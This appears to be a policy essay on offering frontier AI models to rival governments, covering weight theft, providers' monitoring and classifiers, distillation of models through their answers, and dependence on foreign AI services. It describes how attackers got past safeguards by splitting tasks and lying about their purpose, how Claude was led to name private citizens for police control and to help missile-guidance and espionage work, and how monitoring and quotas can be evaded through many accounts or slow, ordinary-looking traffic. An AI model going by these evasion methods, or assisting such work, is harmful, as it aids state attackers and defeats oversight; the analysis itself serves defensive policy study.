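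AI companies behave as though they suspect that spies want their methods at least as much as their models. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. In a filing before its November 2026 stock market listing, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Such a device is much better suited to collecting know-how than to copying a file that is terabytes in size, and an employee with a false identity could help with either, so these incidents fit that suspicion.

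None of these accounts describes a confirmed state theft of a frontier model's weights. That is only weak evidence that no state has succeeded, because the best-resourced operations rarely become public. States are very likely interested in stealing weights, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say with much confidence how often they try or how close they have come.

### Whether lawful access has reduced theft

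There seems to be no direct evidence that legal access to AI models makes states less likely to steal them. A test would compare attempted thefts by similar states with and without access, but most attempts are secret, and the states with access tend to be friendly ones that already had less reason to steal. Indian companies had access to Mythos and Chinese companies did not, but a difference between Indian and Chinese espionage could have many other causes.

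Chinese companies offer the nearest thing to a test in AI, and the result is discouraging. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six of them of using US models' answers to copy the models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. One of the six, Alibaba, is also among the companies whose Singapore subsidiaries OpenAI and Google supply legally, which suggests that lawful access does not remove the motive to copy. However, the alleged copying may have come before the legal access, and the overlap does not show that the subsidiary's accounts played any part in it.

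Access might also reduce the theft of weights in a way the provider would not welcome, by letting the recipient copy the model through its answers instead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observed that this kind of copying bypasses the defences companies have built around the weights. A recipient that could get most of what it wanted this way would have less need to steal the weights.

In at least one clear case of industrial espionage, a lawful customer stole from its supplier. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, bought the software and equipment that controlled its turbines from an American company, American Superconductor. In 2011 it recruited one of the supplier's engineers in Austria to steal the source code, and a US jury convicted it in 2018. Prosecutors said that Sinovel wanted to keep using the technology without paying the more than $800 million it owed. In the calculation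 above, buying the software gave Sinovel a large A, but Sinovel had to pay for it. With the source code, it could keep the benefits, stop paying and alter the product as it liked. A rival state might have similar reasons to steal a frontier model if access were expensive or came with irritating conditions.

One case cannot show how often this happens. Most companies that license software never try to steal it, which suggests that legal use satisfies most customers. But courts can fine those companies and seize their assets, and few of them could use a spy agency to steal the software.

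## Monitoring and usage limits when the customer is a government

Withholding the weights preserves a model's safeguards only if the provider can enforce its terms of use. Developers have built an elaborate system to enforce them on companies and individuals. It works partly because customers who break the rules may lose their business or face the police, and a rival government has much less reason to fear either.

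### How a provider enforces its terms

Developers differ in the details, but the usual steps are these:

1. The provider checks who the customer is. OpenAI asks applicants for its biology research programme to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation.
2. It decides what the customer may do. OpenAI wants a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Anthropic offers one model in two versions, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable 5.1 is for everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted specialists in computer security and the life sciences.
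3. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the model, check requests and answers for prohibited content. On Fable 5 they also check the files and web pages that the model reads, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. When a classifier fires, it blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. The developer has also trained the model itself to refuse some requests.
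4. Rate limits cap how much each customer can ask. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, so that probing the safeguards costs money.
5. The provider keeps logs. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage with Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, where a check on each request alone would not detect it.
6. Automated systems search the logs for suspicious patterns, and people review the results to separate misuse from false alarms.
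7. The provider suspends accounts that break the rules. It may also warn victims, inform the authorities and improve its classifiers.

Identity checks, classifiers and rate limits can stop harmful work before it happens. Logs and human review usually reveal it later, when suspending access can only prevent more of it.

### What changes when the customer is a state

Identity checks are good at catching impostors, but a state can pass them without forging anything. It can supply real ministry officials and found an institute whose official mission fits whatever purpose the provider wants to see. The provider would need an intelligence service's help to find out what the institute really does.

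Officials who apply for access may sincerely tell a provider that their work is peaceful when it is part of a weapons programme. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that developed biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

A state can also divide a project among several agencies so that no single account reveals the project's purpose. A formal agreement would help the provider by identifying the government's accounts, which it could then analyse together. But the government could still do the most revealing work through covert accounts or on other models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists at civilian and military institutions covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. A Chinese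 defence researcher whom Anthropic caught was running another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

Military and civilian work are hard to separate even within one group of users. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers developing a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them did only ordinary commercial work. It also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable military potential. Banning every institution with military ties would stop much harmless research, while admitting all civilian projects would let in some that serve the armed forces.

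The provider would also need the right to inspect what the customer had done, which even friendly companies dislike. Many firms objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage of logs, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

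Warning the customer about suspected misuse suits a bank, which wants to know if someone has stolen its password. But if a ministry had ordered the misuse itself, the warning would go to the culprit and reveal which activity had attracted attention. With a rival state, the provider would have to hold the logs and review them itself. Many American companies found it hard to accept even the storage of logs, and a government that fears espionage would like it even less.

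Suspending access also becomes more difficult. Developers routinely ban criminals' accounts, but the provider state would probably want to approve cutting off a foreign ministry, because that is a diplomatic act. The developer would also lose its simplest reason for a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned two researchers who were working on toxins, but it did so because they were in countries it does not serve. A state with official access would not be breaking that rule, so the developer would have to show that the work itself was forbidden.

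A contract could reduce some of these problems. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outside safety testers only the access they need, for a limited time. A contract could apply the same principles to a government by giving each agency a separate account that covers named tasks and expires unless both sides renew it. Letting an account expire would cause a smaller diplomatic quarrel than suspending it.

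### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic learned of an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the roughly thirty targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

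The model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign by Anthropic's estimate. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second.

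Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed at the start because the operators lied about their purpose and gave the model tasks that looked legitimate one at a time. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, but only after the campaign was under way. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took.

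Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Banning the group from Claude would not remove those teams from the networks, since they no longer needed the model to keep their access.

Still, monitoring let Anthropic reconstruct the operation from its records, warn the affected organisations and improve its classifiers. It could not have done this if the operation had used stolen weights.

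The group was also rather easy to notice. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski stressed that its tools were mostly ordinary open-source software and that the coordination and volume were what was new. A more patient group could work slowly enough to look like a normal customer. Claude's false results, such as passwords that did not work, also slowed the attackers because people had to check them. A provider cannot rely on these errors as a safeguard, because they will matter less as models become more reliable.

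### The classifiers added to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much stronger safeguards. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of them, the US government ordered restrictions that took the model offline. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

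Before the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the US government's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

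The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the model would hold up against techniques a state's specialists might discover. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. At the time of the relaunch, nobody had found a method that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour in Fable 5, although expert testers were still trying.

Even a very good classifier depends on other safeguards, such as account suspension. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the provider suspends the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A state with 100 separate accounts gets 500 attempts, which raises the chance above 99 percent unless the provider connects the accounts. These numbers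 are only illustrative. Real attempts resemble one another, which helps the provider spot them, and Anthropic expects that the few answers its new classifier lets through would lack the detail an attacker needs.

Stronger classifiers also block more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin against dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier added in June flagged even more routine programming.

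Anthropic has since made the safeguards more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model after an update in August. With Fable 5.1, security classifiers interrupted work in Claude Code about 60 percent less often, partly because Anthropic now let the model look for software flaws, though it still did not let the model build tools to exploit them.

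The safeguards protect less against a rival that can already do the blocked work without the model. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Blocking Fable 5 from such work therefore denies China very little, but blocking the most advanced hacking denies it a good deal because American models lead there.

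### State-linked users caught in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers eight months of misuse, much of it by people working for or with governments. These cases show how the safeguards perform against people with a state's aims. They are an imperfect guide to how a ministry with official access would behave, because these users had no such access and many disguised their location.

The classifiers worked best on the subjects Anthropic had built them for. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt a bird flu virus to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that most of the help those two models gave was clerical. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group developing spyware,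 but the safeguards were less consistent when the group divided up the work.

Blocking a request does not always stop the project. The platform that served virologists began sending requests to other companies' models when Claude refused them. One of the virus projects the platform served continued, and Claude still helped edit some of the results.

In other cases monitoring only revealed what had already happened. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the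 country's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local computers and uses a local model, so banning the consultant stopped further development but left the system working.

Some safeguards failed or did not apply. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese operation that monitored dissent, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another case, a customer of a covert reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete research application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Opus 5 also answers biology questions that Fable 5 blocks. Switching to the weaker model limits the help a user gets, but that help may still be substantial.

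Only one of the cases, a campaign to copy a model through its answers, involved the Fable or Mythos models. This may mean that the stronger safeguards work, or that the people who defeated them have not been caught, since the report covers only misuse that was detected.

### Three requests from a ministry

Supporters of monitored access argue that it keeps safeguards in force. How far this is true depends on what the recipient asks for.

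Suppose a rival's energy ministry wants to find and repair flaws in the software that runs its power grid. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search readable source code for flaws, but Anthropic's safeguards send two other kinds of work to a weaker model: analyzing compiled programs and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A ministry that bought its control equipment abroad may have only the compiled programs, so it would get weaker help with much of this legitimate work.

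Anthropic gives vetted defenders more access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would run inside a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. At launch, only American organisations could get direct access to its successor, Mythos 5.1. A rival state might reasonably receive the scanning product without direct access to the model, since this would help it repair its software but leave it less freedom to use the model for other purposes. Monitoring would still not show whether the ministry using the product reported a flaw or kept it for an attack.

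Suppose the ministry wants to test a foreign power grid without permission. It might claim that it owned the grid, and the provider could demand proof of ownership and check which network the model was connecting to. These checks would probably stop a careless attempt. But a state could buy the same equipment, build a replica in a laboratory and ask for help testing that. To the provider, the request would look just like a ministry examining its own grid. The logs might later connect the session to an attack on the real grid, which would help investigators but would not have prevented the attack.

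The chemistry question is the hardest. Suppose a health ministry asks for help designing variants of a natural toxin that blocks nerve signals. The result could be a painkiller or a poison. Medicine has many such cases. Scientists developed captopril, for example, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Fable 5.1 passes most questions about toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, whoever asks.

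The two toxin researchers whom Anthropic banned had worked largely unimpeded because its classifiers were designed to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction, not experts working on new compounds. Both worked on state-supported programmes and described their aims as largely medical. One told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in official progress reports, which is suspicious but does not prove that the researcher wanted a weapon. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is to vet the users.

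Vetting is much more useful for a university than for a rival state. A government can confirm what a university's laboratories do and punish them for lying, but when the customer is a rival state, the government vouching for the laboratory is itself under suspicion. American intelligence agencies judge that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. A cautious provider would therefore not let such a state use its strongest model for any work in chemistry or biology, and the state would lose much of the help with new medicines that makes access attractive.

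## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distill those models. A rival state with official access would be well placed to try. Classifiers that look for dangerous requests offer little protection, because a student can learn a good deal from answers to ordinary questions about mathematics and programming.

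### How answers become a new model

A laboratory that wanted to distill a competitor's model would go through roughly these steps:

1. It collects prompts on the skills it wants the student to learn.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning as it can get.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code in them to see whether it works.
4. It trains a model of its own to predict the saved answers, one piece of text at a time.
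5. It trains the student further by reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems by itself and a program rewards the attempts that succeed.

The teacher can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude do this against set criteria, and such grades can serve as the rewards in the last step.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible next word, which is much more informative than the one word the teacher chose. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, explains that commercial APIs do not reveal these probabilities in full. Copiers therefore now train on the finished text. Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3.

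Even a student model that matched every answer the teacher gives would not have the teacher's weights, since two models can give the same answers with quite different weights. Recovering the weights through queries is a separate line of research. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces it to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed decision trees and small neural networks from a moderate number of queries.

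In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. In that layer, the model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix to score every entry in its vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. Anyone who obtains enough complete lists can work out *h* and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make this harder. The method did not reach the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights, and a rival state would get much further with distillation.

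### What the student learns

How much the student model improves depends on the task and on the student's starting ability. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on summaries of the reasoning of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 3.4 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On the much harder MATH set, the model's score rose only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

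Larger students sometimes gain less. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested one distillation method on students of four sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and 3.7 on programming. The student with 8 billion weights lost one point on mathematics and gained 0.6 on programming, although it had plenty of room to improve on both tests. A Chinese laboratory's main model is hundreds of times larger than any of these students, so we can't predict its gains from these figures.

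A small student model can match a frontier model on a narrow task. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five frontier models jointly scored which parts of 10,000 documents would hold readers' attention. A student with 8 billion weights, trained on those scores, predicted real readers' attention about as well as the best single frontier model. A ministry that wanted one cheap, specialised tool could probably build it from frontier models' answers.

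Skills and facts may transfer differently from a teacher model to a student model. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested them separately by giving one teacher extra facts and another a new way of combining facts. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the first teacher answered every question about the extra facts but almost none that needed the new skill, and the second did the reverse. Students learned the skill but not the facts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them, so the teacher has little chance to pass on a fact that the student never writes. A student trained on the teacher's saved answers can learn the facts in them, but the copier has to ask for those facts first.

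A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up behaviors that nobody meant to copy. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with teacher models that had been given a bias towards deleting things. Student models with 8 billion weights then chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent without the biased teacher, though the rate varied widely between training runs. A state that copied a rival's model might therefore also copy faults it didn't know about.

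A provider may not be able to keep dangerous skills out of a copy just by refusing dangerous questions. Anthropic found that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. Its experiments also suggest that training a copy on a model's general reasoning can make the copy better at biology or hacking, even when the saved exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic has a strong interest in restricting distillation, but this result is plausible because people who reason better usually do better at most technical work.

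### The accusations of 2026

According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had new methods of hiding it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites an incident, reported by Google, in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, testified in April that xAI had made similar accusations.

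Anthropic has published the most detail about this kind of copying. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to lawmakers in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic accused seven laboratories and gave figures for five of them.

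| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |

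Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from companies that resell access to Claude.

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation common practice and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's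 Commerce Ministry said the American government's charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Tian is right that the technique is common, but that is not a defense against the charge of using false accounts. Anthropic bases its attributions on its own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, although it says other companies confirmed some of these attributions. Large-scale copying very probably took place, given how detailed Anthropic's description is.

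It is much less clear how much the copying helped. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and neither was released until later in 2025. The agencies may have named the right companies and only got the dates wrong, but because of the error there is reason to be cautious about their account of which model was distilled from which.

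*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a student model a good start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without copied examples. American laboratories pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese laboratories could do the same, though it would cost them more than copying. The essay's technical argument is sound, although Zyphra is not a neutral party because it also trains on other models' answers.

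Lambert broadly agrees. In February, Interconnects called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. It estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's came to 150 to 400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), which it considered enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's July traffic was about 80 times its February total, so the judgement about DeepSeek is out of date.

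The sceptics and the agencies disagree about Kimi K3, Moonshot's model. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had any effect. The dates support Lambert's view, because the June shutdown left customers with only three days of access to Fable 5 before July, when government testers were already trying Kimi K3.

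Lambert concedes that distillation is probably very useful when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics. This exception matters for monitored access because a rival would most want help where its own models are weakest.

### How much a national quota would allow

Suppose a provider lets a rival country make ten million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each. That is ten billion tokens a day, a reasonable amount for a country whose hospitals, universities and ministries all use the model.

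Suppose a useful distillation set contains 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. Both numbers are assumptions, but Lambert puts typical sets for this stage of training at around a million prompts. The set would total four billion tokens, or 40 percent of one day's quota. Lambert's team used a larger set for Olmo 3, with 20 billion tokens.

| Share of the quota used for copying | Time to collect 4 billion tokens | Time to collect 20 billion tokens |
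|---|---|---|
| All of it | 9.6 hours | 2 days |
| 10 percent | 4 days | 20 days |
| 1 percent | 40 days | 200 days |
| 0.1 percent | 400 days | 5½ years |

At 1 percent of the quota, the rival could collect the smaller set in under six weeks while the other 99 percent of its traffic remained genuine. If the rival spent its whole quota on copying, the provider would have to limit the country to about 11 million tokens a day, or roughly 11,000 ordinary requests, to make the collection take a year. That limit is a thousandth of the original quota. A volume cap generous enough for national use therefore cannot prevent distillation by itself.

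Limits on individual users would not help much either. If 100,000 officials have accounts, each needs to supply only eight long answers. Their government could collect these without the officials' knowledge by saving the exchanges as they pass through its own network.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes judging a defence by how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts it has and what the interface reveals. A quota limits only the number of queries. A government whose officials use a model all day also has a vast supply of realistic prompts, which Lambert thinks are often the hardest part of the set to obtain.

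The calculation shows only how quickly a state could gather the text. Filtering it, training on it and then doing reinforcement learning would take skilled people, many chips and probably months.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Hiding the model's reasoning was the most effective defence tested in *DistillGuard* (2026), though it helped only on tasks that depend on reasoning. Rewording the answers without changing their meaning did little. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, but Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique, to extract the full reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer, which matters when an official is about to act on its advice.

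A provider can also change the wording of answers to make them worse training material. Allouah and colleagues found that the leading method took about 2.9 times as long as normal to generate answers on school mathematics, while their own took 1.6 times as long. Both protected less than earlier tests had suggested. Against the strongest defences, a model trained with extra weight on the most instructive answers scored roughly 50 percent higher than one trained on all answers equally.

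The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected copiers, so other users still get unaltered answers. But a hospital wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. The companies accused of distillation already test for such alterations, and a rival government that discovered the practice would have good reason to distrust every answer it had received.

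Looking for patterns in usage affects honest users less. Anthropic says copiers stand out by sending huge numbers of similar prompts about a few valuable skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Providers also look for signs that many accounts belong to one organisation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before the model's reasoning, which also inconveniences some legitimate programmers.

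A rival government could avoid most of this detection. It would not need false accounts, and if it saved its officials' ordinary exchanges with the model, the provider would see nothing unusual. The copying would take place on the government's own computers. SenseTime's purchase of ordinary users' transcripts suggests that such material is worth buying.

Contracts already forbid customers to train competing models, but punishing those who do it anyway is difficult. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. Uren doubts that Washington would use strong penalties, since in June the administration held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If a rival state had official access, the provider could at least withdraw it after a breach. To prove the breach, the provider would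 probably need to inspect the rival's laboratories. A broad ban on training with the model's answers could also stop a university from using them to train a small model for a minority language.

Watermarks could supply some of the proof of copying. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice, so honest users would lose very little. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a student model trained on watermarked text carries detectable traces of the watermark. However, the provider could test for these traces only after the student had been trained, and only if it could query the student. Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a copier can remove the watermark by rewording the answers before training.

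The surest defence is to stop offering an API and sell only finished products. Interconnects predicts that no leading laboratory will risk this, because an API is so basic to the business. Removing the API would also prevent a ministry from building the model into its own programs.

### How close this comes to handing over the weights

API access transfers capability, but more slowly and less completely than handing over the weights. A state that receives the weights has the whole model on the first day, while one that distills has to choose which skills to copy and needs a capable model of its own to start from. Anthropic notes that distillation also takes a minimum amount of computing power, so chip controls limit it. A country with few chips and no serious AI developer could build little more than a few specialised tools from millions of saved answers.

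China has the developers to copy a model through its answers. The provider can stop them from learning from its next model by ending their access, but they keep what they have already learned. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once its capabilities have spread.

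Official access to the models now on general sale might add less to copying than it seems, because Chinese laboratories already reach those models through resellers, at prices that Uren puts as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official ones. Legal access would make copying more convenient and reliable, but refusing it might not slow China much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a complete end to distillation would be only a temporary setback, mainly for the smaller independent laboratories.

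The risk is greater for models that the public cannot use. By September Anthropic had seen no attempt to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Its safeguards had also protected Fable 5, which is on general sale. Zhipu tried to copy that model's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models with weaker safeguards. If a rival state got API access to Mythos, with the safeguards loosened so that its officials could find flaws in their own software, Chinese laboratories would have a source to copy from that they do not have now. Offering only the code-scanning product would also reduce this risk, because a student model would learn far less from the product's repairs than from Mythos's full account of how it found each flaw.

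## Dependence on a foreign AI service

Theft and distillation are risks for the provider, while the recipient risks becoming dependent on a service that a rival controls.

### When use becomes dependence

A country depends on a foreign AI service if losing it would be harmful and replacing it would take a long time. Heavy use alone does not make a country dependent. A ministry may send an American model a million requests a day and still be able to move them to another model over a weekend.

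A simple formula shows why speed matters so much. Let *v* be what the service is worth each day, *f* what the best fallback is worth each day, *T* the number of days until the country has an equal replacement, and *s* the one-off cost of switching. Losing the service then costs

(*v* − *f*)*T* + *s*.

Take two invented cases. A hospital gets 100 a day from a model that writes up consultations. The fallback is worth 90, an equal replacement takes 10 days to arrange, and switching costs 50, so the hospital loses 10 × 10 + 50 = 150. An agency that defends government networks also gets 100 a day, but its fallback is worth only 40. If the country's own developers are seven months behind, it waits about 210 days and loses 60 × 210 + 50 = 12,650, more than 80 times as much. (The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because the fallback would improve during the wait.)

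Most everyday services are like the hospital. The think tank ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, and estimates that DeepSeek V4 costs about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. Switching still takes preparation. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their operations stopped mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

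Cyber defence depends on frontier models for some tasks more than others. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first seldom require one. A frontier model helps more with finding an attacker's route through a network before the attacker does. When British and American government testers tried models on a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all the steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A defender who lost access to the American models would fall back to roughly Kimi K3's level, while attackers would keep whatever models they already had.

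Many governments already want frontier models for this work. ORF Middle East reports that India's finance minister called an emergency meeting about Mythos in April 2026, and that Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access. A Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume that the country would always get frontier models early. A country that wants a model becomes dependent on it only once it has reorganised its defences around the model and let other tools and skills lapse.

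Dependence would be most dangerous in military planning, and even the Pentagon has had trouble with a supplier's terms. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes how Claude entered classified American networks in 2025 under conditions that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. In June the president issued a memorandum directing American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. A rival's general staff would be unlikely to use the service directly, but it could still depend on shipyards, railways and software contractors that use the civilian service every day.

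### How a network becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary commerce can give one state power over many others. It describes the world economy as a set of networks whose nodes are banks, computers or companies. A few nodes, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest.

Hubs grow partly because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Some services, such as telephone networks, also become more useful as more people join them. A central operator sees more business than anyone else and learns from it, which attracts still more customers. To displace an established hub, a challenger must offer something better and persuade many users to move at the same time. Even the internet came to rely on central points, though its designers wanted none, and about 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the traffic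 between continents.

The companies that built these hubs were looking for profit and efficiency. Governments found political uses for them later, and Farrell and Newman distinguish two:

- The panopticon effect is the power to watch what passes through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.
- The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from a hub, or to punish them for using it.

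To monitor others through a hub or cut them off from it, a state needs physical or legal control over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make its operator obey. This explains why the United States could monitor the internet better than it could use it to cut other countries off. Many of the largest internet companies were American, and under a programme called PRISM the government could compel them to hand over foreigners' data. A former director of the National Security Agency called this "a home game for us." But in 2019 Washington had no comparable system for ordering those companies to shut other countries out. The European Union had a similar difficulty with SWIFT, the bank messaging network based in Belgium, because it had no strong sanctions agency of its own.

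### How well the theory fits hosted AI

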